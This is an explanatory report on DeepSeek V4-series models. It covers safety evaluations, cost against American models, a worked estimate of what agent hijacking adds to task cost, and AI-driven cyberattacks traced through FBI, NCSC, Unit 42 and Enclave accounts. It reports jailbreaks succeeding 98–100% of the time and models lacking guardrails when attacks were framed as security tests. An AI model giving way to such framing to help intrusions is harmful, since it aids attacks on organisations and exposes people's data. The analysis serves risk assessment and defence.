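| CAISI, May 2026 | V4-Pro preview | Cost on tasks both models solved | From 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini |
| FAR.AI, May 2026 | V4-Pro preview | Attempts to bypass safeguards | 98–100% succeeded |
| Prime Intellect, November 2026 | V4.1-Flash | Harmful requests on three benchmarks | Refused 98%, 97% and 83% |

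R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in CAISI's tests. FAR.AI's result suggests that the weakness carried over into the V4 family, since a public jailbreak written for V4-Pro's predecessor still worked without changes. V4.1-Flash's high refusal rates don't contradict this, because a model can refuse most harmful requests on a standard benchmark and still be jailbroken by a determined attacker.

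V4-Flash-0731 may differ from V4-Pro in how well it resists jailbreaks, because the July post-training could have made it safer or less safe. It probably doesn't resist them well, but nobody has published a measurement.

CAISI has a political role as well as a technical one. It carried out its 2025 evaluation in response to a White House plan for competing with China, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI's second evaluation was more favourable to DeepSeek on cost. On five of seven benchmarks, V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price.

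That comparison understates how cheap V4-Pro was in May, because CAISI used the list prices from before DeepSeek's 75 percent discount. At the discounted prices, V4-Pro would have cost 65 to 88 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks. The August increase removed much of this advantage. At peak hours, output then cost 14 percent more than CAISI had assumed and cache hits cost three times as much, although new input still cost less.

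Censorship matters a great deal to a customer who wants a summary of Chinese politics, though it matters little to one who wants a bug fixed. Switching hosts does not remove bias that comes from training.

### What a hijacked agent could cost

Hijacking matters more for most buyers, because DeepSeek designed the July version for agent work. The expected damage belongs in the cost of a task:

full cost per task = price + chance of a hijack × damage

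Suppose attackers hijack an agent running on Claude Fable 5 in one task out of 100,000, and an agent running on V4-Flash 12 times as often. If each hijack does $1,000 of damage, hijacks add an average of 1 cent per task to Fable 5's $3.15 and 12 cents to V4-Flash's 3 cents. V4-Flash then costs 15 cents per task, five times its price but still far below Fable 5's $3.16. The two models would cost the same if each hijack did about $28,000 of damage.

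These rates are invented, and the factor of 12 comes from a model released more than a year before V4-Flash-0731. But the example shows that the risk depends mainly on what the agent can access. An agent that sorts public documents can do little harm, while one with access to a company's payments could easily cause $28,000 in damage. The consultancy Gartner recommends V4-Flash for high-volume work, but advises companies to use V4 models first on tasks that are not critical to the business.

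### Cheaper attacks

A price cut also makes attacks cheaper. CyberGym tests whether an agent can reproduce known security flaws in real software. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash scored 76.7 percent, up from 38.7 percent for the preview. If an attempt costs the same with both versions, the higher score alone cuts the cost of each success by about half.

On 285 difficult security exercises chosen by CAISI, DeepSeek's V4-Pro preview solved an estimated 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. But DeepSeek's models are cheap enough for an attacker to try very often.

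*DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* (Tsarimi, 2026) reports that the security company Enclave tested V4.1-Flash on 15 practice targets. The model broke into all 11 that had a security flaw, for a total of $4.65, or 42 cents each. It failed on the four where the flaw had been fixed. The total covers only the runs that Enclave accepted, so the full bill may have been higher. At 42 cents each, 10,000 attempts would cost $4,200, while a model a hundred times as expensive would raise the bill to $420,000, which many criminals could not pay.

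The list price hardly matters to some attackers, because they don't pay for their tokens. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an Amazon study of groups that stole access keys for AI models and used them to pay for the search for more keys.

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegal resellers of model access. The attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. They were easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools may be stealthier.

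### Whether anyone has tied an attack to V4-Flash

The FBI has come closest to naming V4-Flash. Its alert of 13 November concerns Artex, an open-source program that directs a language model through the stages of a break-in. According to Greig, the FBI found that "DeepSeek Flash family models" were the most used on the Artex systems that attackers controlled. It attributed this to the models' abilities, their low cost and their lack of visible guardrails when a user presents the work as a security test.

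According to the alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), malicious use of Artex had begun by August. The alert lists attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the data of about 67,000 people. V4-Flash was DeepSeek's current Flash model in August and early September, before V4.1-Flash replaced it, so attackers very probably used V4-Flash for some of this activity. But the FBI did not name a version, and no published account appears to link a particular victim to V4-Flash-0731.

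Earlier cases involve DeepSeek but not this version. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a hacker in China who ran an attacking agent through DeepSeek's own API in May 2026. Every attempt by the agent that Unit 42 recovered had failed, but the hacker broke into several organisations by conventional means. The agent accidentally exposed the hacker's files to the internet, which is how Unit 42 found them.

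The hacker had tried American models too. OpenAI's systems refused requests that broke its rules, and the company disabled an account it believes belonged to the same person. A supplier can take these steps only for a model on its own servers. Once attackers have downloaded the weights, neither DeepSeek nor anyone else can cut off their access.

Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they started using AI, according to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5. The firm could not always tell which model the groups used. Most of the increase probably came before V4-Flash-0731 was released, because the article appeared less than four weeks after the release.

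### The benefit to defenders

The usual reply to these concerns is that defenders can use the same models. A company can test its own systems for the same few cents and fix any flaws before an attacker finds them. In an assessment of AI's effect on cyber threats up to 2027, the NCSC expected capable open models to make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence.

There is some evidence that AI is helping defenders. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

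Defenders still have the harder task, because an attacker's agent can fail many times with little consequence, while a defender's agent can cause damage by wrongly shutting down a working system. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* therefore warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

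A cheap model also does little to speed up repairs. Someone has to test each fix and install it on every affected machine, often without interrupting a service that people depend on. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the FBI's latest advice, which is to contain attacks automatically and have a person approve payments.
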